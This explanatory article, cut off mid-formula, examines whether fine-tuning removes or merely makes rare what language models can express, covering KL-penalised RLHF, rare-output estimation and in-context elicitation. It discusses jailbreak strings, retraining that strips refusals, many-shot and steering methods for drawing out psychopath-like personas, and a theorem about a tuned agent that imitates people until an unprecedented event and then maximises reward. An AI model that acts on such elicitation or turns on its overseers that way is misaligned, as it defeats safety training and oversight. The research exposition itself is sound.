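# Does fine-tuning restrict what a language model can express, or only shift its typical behaviour?

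## Language models, fine-tuning and three meanings of "can express"

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, web pages and code, which produces a base model. They then train it further on chosen examples, preferences or rewards, so that it answers questions usefully instead of continuing whatever document it appears to be in. People call this second stage either fine-tuning or post-training.

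Fine-tuning makes some behaviours common and others rare. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude seldom insults anyone or expresses despair, and it lays out its answers in a recognisable way. Its base model was trained on text containing millions of insults and could produce them. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning destroys that ability or leaves it intact but unused. The answer matters to a novelist who wants an assistant to write a convincing villain, and to anyone who hopes that training has permanently removed a dangerous behaviour.

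### From a prompt to a reply

A model reads text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The same prompt can therefore give different replies. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

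Temperature controls how strongly the program favours high-scoring tokens. If there are only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. The lowest-scoring token's probability falls to 0.03% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 9% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 100%. A developer can change the temperature at will because doing so doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

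A base model's output can look odd. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. The result resembles the fragments of text found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

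A base model can nevertheless act as a rough assistant if the prompt provides suitable context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The model still only predicts text, but after fourteen such conversations the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. The post compares the base model to an author who has to keep track of what each character believes and wants. The characters the model learns to simulate are its personas, and the helpful assistant is one of many.

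### How developers fine-tune a model

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the base model's training objective and changes the data. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. Lambert counts roughly 10,000 such examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for later models, and about a million for Tülu 3. The training data includes only answers to imitate, with no examples of what to avoid. Unwanted replies still become less likely because probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of good answers lowers the combined probability of all others.

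Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole replies. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments as a single score. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, optimising for its score without restraint makes the answers worse. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from where it started. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward model is replaced by an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

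Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, does not use a reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. Either method will make a rude answer rare if it is rejected in enough pairs.

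These methods all shift probability by changing weights. None has a separate step that deletes a behaviour, and the dispute is over whether a large enough shift has the same effect as deletion.

### Three tests for a rude reply

Lambert uses the example of a user who tells an assistant that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. He contrasts a blunt answer (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) with a warm one that opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. A harsher reply might sneer at the user for leaving it so late, and another might say that nothing ever works out, so why bother with the slides. The web contains plenty of both kinds of reply, and a base model has learned from them. A fine-tuned assistant almost never writes either as its default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt asks for no particular viewpoint, style or character.

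Can it still write them? People who ask this may mean any of three things, and each has its own test.

Under the probability test, a model can express the sneering reply if that reply has a probability above zero after the user's plain message. The reply then belongs to the model's support, the set of outputs that the model could in principle produce. Someone with access to the weights can calculate the probability without waiting for the reply to appear, by feeding it in after the prompt and multiplying the probabilities that the network gives to each token. But any particular reply of forty tokens is very improbable. Even an ordinary answer has a probability of about one in a trillion if each token has a probability of one half. The total probability of all sneering replies is more informative, and researchers can estimate it by sampling. If that total is one in 100,000, a company that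 answers ten million such messages will send about a hundred sneering replies.

This test is so easy to pass that even strings of random characters pass it, because the softmax formula gives every token a nonzero probability. People who ask whether an assistant can be rude almost always want to know more than whether a rude reply has a nonzero probability.

The prompting test is whether ordinary instructions or examples can get the model to produce the reply. The user might ask for an answer in the voice of a burnt-out colleague who has lost patience, or paste in three sneering exchanges and let the model add a fourth. In-context steerability is how well a model takes on the viewpoint or style that a prompt specifies. A model might do this only partly, for example by sneering for one sentence and then offering breathing exercises. "Ordinary" excludes strings that no user would think of writing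 and that a computer search has found by trial against the weights. Marks and colleagues print one, a jumble of half-phrases and stray punctuation of a kind that makes models comply with harmful requests, and they treat such strings as exploiting bugs.

The retraining test checks whether a little further training, say on a few dozen sneering answers, brings the reply back. The amount matters because enough training will teach a network things it never knew. One remedy is to train a control network that never learned to sneer on the same answers, and see whether the fine-tuned model learns faster. Another is to measure how much information the adaptation needs. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, look for the shortest computer program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on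 a task. The program may contain training examples, a small change to the weights, or just a prompt, so all of these can be compared in bits. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits gets it to performance δ. They don't name the b at which adaptation stops being superficial, because they see no principled way of choosing it. That seems right, and it means that any claim about "a little training" should state the amount.

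A model can pass one of these tests and fail another because the probability test changes neither the prompt nor the weights, the prompting test changes the prompt, and the retraining test changes the weights.

Suppose a model has been fine-tuned to answer every request for rudeness with a polite refusal. It passes the probability test because sneering replies keep some minute probability, but it fails the prompting test because no ordinary prompt produces them. The underlying ability may still be intact, in which case training on a few dozen examples removes the refusal and the model passes the retraining test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, also treats specialised prompts and a small amount of further training as separate ways to recover a skill that seems lost.

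Suppose a model could once write insults in eighteenth-century naval slang, but training has erased the slang. The model has lost an ability, but the probability test doesn't detect the loss, because every sequence of tokens still has a probability above zero. Prompts that don't supply the vocabulary will produce such insults only by luck, and relearning the slang will take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

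A model may sneer once in a billion replies by default but do it fluently when someone asks. This is probably the most common case. The default rate then shows how the model tends to behave, but very little about what it can express.

A learned prior is a tendency acquired in training that enough evidence in the context can override, whereas a hard constraint is a limit that no context can override. One good sneer on request shows that whatever held the model back was at most a learned prior, but a hundred failed prompts do not show a hard constraint, because another prompt might work. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability that it has but does not show by default, through prompts, repeated sampling or a little training.

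### Selection or loss

One view is that post-training selects among behaviours the base model has already learned. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a text predictor as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them, but leaves open how fine-tuning would change this. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) addresses fine-tuning directly with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely before fine-tuning, and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Vergara-Browne and colleagues object, with some justification, that nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", which let supporters and critics argue about different things.

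Anthropic's version is the most explicit about mechanism. In the formal statement of *The persona selection model*, the base model has a distribution over possible assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example is evidence that raises the weight of the personas that would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. To take invented numbers, suppose that one possible assistant in ten is rude at first, and that each polite training answer is twice as likely to come from a courteous assistant as from a rude one. Ten such answers raise the odds against rudeness from 9 to 1 to about 9,200 to 1. More examples raise the odds further, but never to infinity, and rude exchanges in a prompt lower them. On this account, fine-tuning can also teach the model something new. For instance, no persona in the original training text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling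 software tools, so the model has to learn it later.

Lambert is close to this camp. He holds that post-training mostly draws out and amplifies what the base model contains, and he compares the base model to the chassis that a Formula 1 team spends a season improving. But he thinks "superficial", the word in the camp's best-known slogan, is wrong, because reinforcement learning on maths problems can change how a model reasons as well as how it sounds. He also expects the elicitation view to fit light training better than the heavy training used for leading models. His objection is about what training adds, so one could accept it and still believe that the sneering reply remains available to the model.

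The opposing position is that fine-tuning removes some of what a model can express. The forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares a model to a market in which traders bet on the next token. Training on web text enriches the traders who predict it well. Post-training then moves money from the other traders to those who predict the assistant's words, until "the base LLM can no longer generate other kinds of text". The post links this to poor creative writing and to mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few outputs when many would be valid. It makes the claim in passing and offers no experiment, but the worry is reasonable. Nothing in supervised fine-tuning protects a behaviour absent from its examples, and neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Anwar and colleagues discuss.

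How far the two positions conflict depends on whether the broke traders have lost all their money or only most of it. The same post accepts the persona selection model as roughly true, and describes selection as a series of cash transfers between traders who are already rich. A trader with a little money left can still bet it, and can grow rich again if the prompt keeps matching that trader's bets. The claim about creative writing, read literally, is true only if the traders have no money left, so that no prompt could make them rich again.

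## Why fine-tuning makes outputs improbable but not impossible

The softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero, so fine-tuning would have to push a token's score to minus infinity to make its probability exactly zero. This is also true of a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning preserves anything.

A stronger argument starts from the KL penalty that developers usually add to RLHF. The penalty gives a formula for each reply's probability after fine-tuning, given its probability in the base model.

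### The optimum under a KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take a single prompt, and let π0(y) be the base model's probability of giving reply y and π(y) the tuned model's. Then, with natural logarithms,

KL(π, π0) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)]

This is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If r(y) is the reward for reply y, RLHF with a KL penalty is a search for the distribution π that maximises

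J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π0)

The weight β sets how much reward a given departure from the base model costs. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y) in J, and the π0 terms cancel:

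J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at best zero, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

If every reward is finite, exp(r(y)/β) is a positive finite number, so the optimal tuned model gives a reply positive probability exactly when the base model does. For any two replies, the tuned model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β).

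Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the tuned model is the posterior. The persona selection model also treats training as Bayesian updating, but over hidden characters that each have many behaviours, whereas Korbak and colleagues update over whole texts and make no claim about characters. In both cases, the strength of the evidence can be measured by how much it multiplies the odds. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between two texts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward text by about 22,000. Fourteen or fifteen training answers, each twice as likely to come from a courteous assistant as from a rude one, would provide about as much evidence that the assistant is courteous.

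The same analysis shows that, without the penalty, the distribution that maximises reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text and gives every other text exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which models trained for reward alone lost fluency and diversity. The claim that training only reweights outputs therefore depends on β being above zero.

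They also acknowledge gaps in the Bayesian account. There may be no setting of the network's weights that represents the ideal posterior, in which case training only approximates it. And the account doesn't explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the Bayesian interpretation to other ways of conditioning a model on preferences, including some used during pretraining.

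Papers define β differently. Korbak and colleagues multiply the KL term by β, as above. *What is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) multiply it by 1/β. In those two papers, a larger β means a weaker penalty, and a β of 10 is equivalent to 0.1 here.

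### How small a positive probability can get

Suppose that, for some prompt, the base model gives a sneering reply with probability 20% and a helpful one with probability 80%, and that every sneering reply gets a reward 1 lower than every helpful one. The base odds of a sneering reply are 1 to 4, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(−1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a sneer | Expected sneers in ten million conversations |
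|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 8.4% | about 842,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | about 1 in 88,000 | about 114 |
| 0.02 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | about 1 in 2 × 10²² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the top row, the assistant is still noticeably rude. In the bottom row, a company handling ten billion such conversations a day would wait more than five billion years, on average, for one sneering reply. Both probabilities are above zero, but the second is too small to matter in practice.

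Knowing that developers used a KL penalty isn't enough to tell which row applies. Rewards have no natural unit, and the formula depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The penalty also preserves existing behaviours only weakly. Removing the sneers entirely and scaling up the other replies to compensate would give a divergence of only −log(0.8), or 0.22. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.022 units of reward. The optimum keeps a trace of sneering because a tiny probability of it barely lowers the expected reward, but J is only about one millionth of a unit higher there than at complete deletion. That difference is realistically too small to detect in a training run that estimates rewards from samples. In a real network, the probability of sneering stays above zero mostly because the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

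This happens because KL divergence is asymmetric. The direction used in RLHF heavily penalises giving replies that the base model would almost never give, but only lightly penalises dropping replies that it would give. Pretraining uses the opposite direction. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a word with probability p adds −log p to the model's loss whenever it appears in the training text, and that this penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. The lowest-loss policy is therefore to keep a little probability on every word in every context, which gives the base model its broad support.

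Small differences in reward can also have large effects. Dierking and colleagues warn that weak regularisation can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference. A standard reward-model formula sets the chance that annotators prefer the higher-reward answer of two at 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. If 55% prefer one answer and 45% the other, the fitted gap is 0.2. If the base model gives both answers equally often, fine-tuning with regularisation strength β = 0.1 reduces the minority's answer to 12%, and β = 0.02 reduces it to about 1 in 23,000. A mild preference among annotators for familiar-sounding text would grow in the same way, which is one explanation for the loss of variety in default answers.

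### Estimating what almost never happens

The middle row of the table is the one where a nonzero probability matters in practice, yet a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing a sneer. Finding out which row a real model is in therefore requires estimating probabilities too small to observe directly.

An average of 1 in 88,000 can also describe two quite different models. One has a 1 in 88,000 chance of sneering in every conversation. The other always sneers at one prompt in 88,000 and never at the others, so anyone who finds such a prompt can make it sneer.

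Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a case where only the prompt is random. They ran small transformers, with one, two or four layers, at temperature zero, so each model always produced its top-scoring token. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order, and asked how often a given token would come out. They found the true probabilities by running 2³² inputs (about four billion). They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method only 2¹⁶ runs (about 65,000), which is too few for plain sampling to work.

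Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and corrects for this by weighting each input by its original probability divided by its new one. Suppose a token appears only when the input contains a particular word, which one input in a million does. A researcher can put the word in half the inputs and count each hit as two millionths of a hit, which gives the right average from a few runs. This works only if the researcher can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating into its tail, which needs no such inputs. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

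Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with deployed models. For each query they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that looked harmless, because the model refused nearly every time, had small positive values. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure across n queries is

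1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

and a few of the highest values often account for most of it. To forecast those values, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in a test set. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that near the top the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall on a straight line. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set.

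They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using machine-written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

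That is good enough to separate the middle row of the table from the bottom one, which is the comparison that matters. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and users who adapt their prompts after each refusal break that assumption. To save time, Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, as a proxy for the probability that the model gives the information in any wording.

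Real training may stop well short of the optimum. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model samples it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment in which DistilGPT2, a small model, continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The outputs were short enough to calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Under standard methods, that probability dropped quickly, then almost stopped falling. When they added a second network to find bad outputs to train against, it kept falling to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. An experiment with a small model and two-token outputs is weak evidence about a large assistant, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size.

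### A learned prior and a hard constraint

Statisticians distinguish unlikely outcomes from impossible ones. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes a statistical model by two properties. Its support is the range of datasets it gives a probability above zero before seeing any data. Its inductive biases are how it spreads probability over that range.

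*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes a restriction bias, which rules out some functions, from a soft inductive bias, which only favours some over others. Its simplest example of a restriction bias is a model that can represent only straight lines. If the true function is a curve, more data makes this model converge more tightly on a wrong line. A polynomial with thousands of terms can fit the curve, and a suitable prior can still make it favour a line until there is enough evidence for a curve. One way to create this preference is to add a penalty of γ^j w_j² for the coefficient w_j on x^j, with γ above 1. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient on x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty for one of the same size on x. The fitted model will still have a large coefficient on x¹⁰ if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

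These definitions concern datasets, so applying them to a language model is an analogy, with replies in place of datasets and the prompt in place of the observations. A fine-tuned assistant's politeness could then correspond to either an inductive bias, if it is a learned prior, or a gap in the support, if it is a hard constraint.

Perfectly regular behaviour doesn't show whether a model is restricted to that behaviour or only has a strong tendency towards it. For example, engineers build convolutional networks to respond in the same way to an object wherever it appears in an image. Vision transformers have no such rule built in, but Wilson cites a finding that, once trained, they can follow it more closely than convolutional networks, whose other components introduce small errors. An assistant that has been polite in every test so far might likewise have only a strong tendency to be polite.

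The KL formula shows how strongly a prompt would have to favour a sneer to offset the fine-tuning penalty. Suppose a story prompt, with a burnt-out colleague in mid-rant, would make the base model sneer 99% of the time. If the reward model still scores a sneer 1 point lower than other replies, the optimal fine-tuned model at β = 0.1 sneers about once in 220 replies. For it to sneer half the time, the prompt would have to raise the base model's odds of sneering to 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.02 the required odds are 5 × 10²¹ to 1, which no prompt produces. But if the reward model scores sneers and other replies equally when the story calls for a sneer, the formula gives the base model's 99%.

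So a positive probability after a plain prompt doesn't show that politeness is a learned prior in any useful sense. That depends largely on whether training punished sneering everywhere or only where it was unwelcome, which can't be determined from the formula because it takes the rewards as given. If the tuned model's probability of sneering were below one in a billion billion in every context a person might write, it would be correct to call the limit soft, but the distinction would have no practical use.

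### Where real limits come from

The derivation assumes a KL penalty and finite rewards, but supervised fine-tuning normally has no KL penalty. Its loss on a training example is −log π(y*), where y* is the target reply, and this reaches zero only when the target has probability one. As Dierking and colleagues note, when each training prompt has a single target, the ideal solution therefore gives that target probability one and every other reply probability zero.

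A softmax network with finite scores never gives the target token a probability of exactly 1. The gradient on the target token's score is proportional to the probability that other tokens still hold, so it shrinks as the target nears certainty. With two candidate tokens, a score gap of 10 leaves the less likely one with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a gap of 20 leaves it with about 1 in 485 million. The loss sets no lower limit above zero on this probability, and how far it falls depends on details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

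This weakens the guarantee for RLHF too, because developers usually start RLHF from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so π0 in the formula is the supervised model. If supervised fine-tuning has cut sneers to 1 in 22,000, the penalty pulls the final model toward that rate, not the original 20%. RLHF with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 would then reduce sneers to 1 in 485 million.

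Finite rewards are also an assumption. Under the reward-model formula above, if every annotator prefers the same answer, the reward gap that best fits the data is infinite, and only early stopping or some other restraint keeps it finite. Developers can also aim for a probability of exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that gives texts with curse words probability zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A filter can enforce this after generation, without changing the model's weights, by discarding any reply that contains a curse and drawing another.

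Truncated sampling, which many systems use instead of drawing from the full softmax distribution, is a more common source of exact zeros. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and sets the rest to zero. Hewitt and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 large, which assigns "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document opens with "Donald". With p at 0.95, "Trump" is the only word left, so the document can't begin with "Donald Duck".

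Truncation can turn a modest shift from fine-tuning into a complete block. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 90% to a helpful opening word and 6% to a sneering one. With top-p sampling at p = 0.95, the program keeps both. If fine-tuning moves the probabilities to 97% and 1%, the program keeps only the helpful word, and the reply cannot open with the sneering one. A reply that starts kindly may still turn nasty later, but the program applies the same cut at every token. Anyone who controls the sampling settings can remove the block without changing the weights.

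Hewitt and colleagues also give a reason to exclude the least likely words when sampling. They model a language model's output as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution that pretraining adds as a hedge against unexpected words. On this view, a tiny probability may come entirely from the uniform part and reflect no ability. Their example is a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the program draws a word from the uniform part, the context is one that never appeared in the model's training data, and the text becomes nonsense. A fine-tuned assistant forced into a one-in-a-billion opening could in principle also produce nonsense, so the opening's positive probability doesn't establish that the assistant can produce the behaviour.

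The architecture of the output layer imposes a further limit, even without fine-tuning. The network computes each token's score by multiplying a vector of internal features by that token's vector of weights. The translation models that Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) discuss in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* typically have about 1,000 features and 30,000 tokens. Because there are far fewer features than tokens, the network can't produce every ranking of tokens. With four tokens and two features, for example, it can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

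Some tokens may never be able to get the highest score. For example, four tokens' weight vectors might be points on a plane, with three at the corners of a triangle and the fourth inside it. The fourth vector is then a weighted average of the other three, so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the largest of them. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the fourth never appears. Adding a fixed bias to each score complicates the geometry but doesn't remove the problem. At ordinary temperatures, the fourth token still has a positive probability of appearing.

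To find out whether this happens in practice, Grivas and colleagues wrote an algorithm that either finds features that make a given token the most probable or proves that none exist. They checked seven language models and 143 translation models. None of the language models had an unreachable token, but 13 of the translation models did, and the affected tokens were mostly rare, unimportant fragments. The models date from 2022 or earlier, but the result gives no reason to think that this limit explains why a chat assistant doesn't say certain things.

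### Why staying close to the base model is not enough for safety

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safety measure, reasoning that a model which stays close to a predictor of human text will behave roughly as people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this fails because a predictor can't rule out acts that the people it learned from would never perform, so it has to leave some probability on them. This problem is closely tied to the broad support of base models.

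A model that has learned to predict an employee who never gives passwords to strangers might put the chance that the employee does so at 1 in 1,000. This is an excellent prediction, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 from the employee to the model. If a tuned model gives out passwords once in 1,000 requests, its divergence from the predictor is zero, so it incurs no penalty. But its divergence from the employee is infinite, because it sometimes does what the employee never does. KL divergences don't add up like distances on a map, where two places that are each near a third must be near each other.

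The penalty also does little to stop a rare act from becoming fairly common. Raising its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a divergence of about 0.08, less than the 0.22 for deleting the sneers in the earlier example. According to Cohen and colleagues, replacing a measure like KL with total variation distance, which counts only how much probability moves, would be worse, because a system could then move all the probability it is allowed to move onto acts to which the base model assigns zero probability.

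Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose one program imitates a person, and another does the same until some unprecedented event, then maximises reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, say by D bits, so its initial weight is at least 2^−D times that of the first. The two make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. Once it occurs, a tuned model can switch to earning near-maximal reward while diverging from the predictor by only about D bits, however long it continues. More human data makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but the complexity of the simplest one provably grows extremely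 slowly.

The theorem requires that predictor, which nobody can build, and an agent able to find the reward-maximising strategy. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. They applied reinforcement learning to the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, with a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour. The base model assigned some probability to simple behaviours, and training exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that in practice a short program may not be enough to earn near-maximal reward, as the theory assumes it is.

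As a remedy, they propose staying close to a different model, one that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. Such a model wouldn't have to spread probability over acts it can't rule out. Like the ideal predictor, the version with proven guarantees can't be computed, and they say they lack the tools to test an approximation.

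## How context draws out behaviour that fine-tuning made rare

An assistant that sneers in one conversation out of 88,000 may still sneer readily once the prompt contains some sneering. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much is needed.

### Examples in a prompt as evidence

Suppose that the assistant in a conversation is either a sneering character or a polite one, and that the prompt is the only clue to which. Then

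odds of sneering after the prompt = odds before it × P(prompt | sneering character) / P(prompt | polite character)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which equals 1 if the prompt fits both characters equally well and exceeds 1 if it fits the sneering one better. When a prompt contains several examples that are independent given the character, their likelihood ratios multiply.

Suppose the odds that a fine-tuned assistant will act as a sneering character rather than a polite one start at 1 to 88,000, and a user pastes in sneering replies to earlier messages. Each reply is five times as likely to come from the sneering character as from the polite one. Seven replies bring the odds to 78,125 to 88,000, just short of even, and an eighth brings them to about 4.4 to 1. The base model in the earlier example started at 1 to 4 and would need only one such reply to pass even odds, so fine-tuning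 has raised the number the user must supply from one to eight.

Now take another assistant with the same default rate, whose training also cut the factor per example from 5 to 1.2.

| Sneering examples in the prompt | Chance of a sneer, factor of 5 | Chance of a sneer, factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 8 | 82% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20 | practically 100% | 1 in 2,300 |
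| 63 | practically 100% | 53% |

These assistants start with the same low odds of showing the behaviour, so a tester who sends only plain messages can't tell them apart. Those low odds reflect a shifted prior, while the factor of 1.2 reflects a weakened response to context. The weakened response does far more to prevent users from eliciting the behaviour.

An instruction is also evidence. If a request for the voice of a burnt-out colleague multiplies the odds of sneering over politeness by 10,000, it has the same effect as between five and six of the stronger examples. This is why one sentence of instruction can sometimes shift a model's behaviour as much as a page of demonstrations.

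### Measuring the starting odds and the weight of each example

Real models roughly follow this pattern. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small fine-tuned model from Meta, using questionnaires for five characters: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian schemer, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire contained 1,000 statements, and the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each one. The in-character answer was no for half the statements, so the model could not pass for the character just by tending to agree.

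The experimenters put up to 128 questions with in-character answers in the prompt, then measured the probability of an in-character answer to a new question. As they added examples, this probability barely changed at first, rose steeply when it was near 50%, and then levelled off. The numbers in the table's middle column follow the same pattern.

However, the model's log-odds grew in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a constant that discounts later ones, rather than by a constant amount per example. Suppose, for example, that α is one half and the first sneering reply multiplies the odds by 5. The user then needs 51 examples to pass even odds, rather than the eight needed if every reply multiplied the odds by 5. If the first reply multiplies them by only 1.2, the user needs about 3,900. Assuming a fixed factor per example therefore makes a rare behaviour look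 easier to recover than it is.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested a way of changing behaviour without changing the prompt. A network passes text through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. Researchers can average the activations on texts that show a trait, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes. This is activation steering. Its effect added to that of the examples:

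log-odds of the in-character answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, b is the log-odds with neither steering nor examples, and a and γ set how strongly steering and examples count. With the idealised factor of 5, steering that multiplied the odds by 125 would cut the number of examples needed from eight to five. After the experimenters fitted the four constants to part of the data, the formula predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples at which in-character answers became more likely than the model's usual ones, with a correlation of 0.97. In this formula, fine-tuning would lower b if it only shifted the prior, and would lower γ if it weakened the response to context.

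The fit is impressive, but Bigelow and colleagues chose characters they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The result therefore shows how recovery proceeds when it happens, without measuring how often it is possible. They also report that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, and that very strong steering no longer works predictably. Answering yes or no in character is also much easier than writing a page in character.

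Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about which quantity training changes. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example after seeing n examples of the same behaviour:

p(n) = [P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋] / [P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋]

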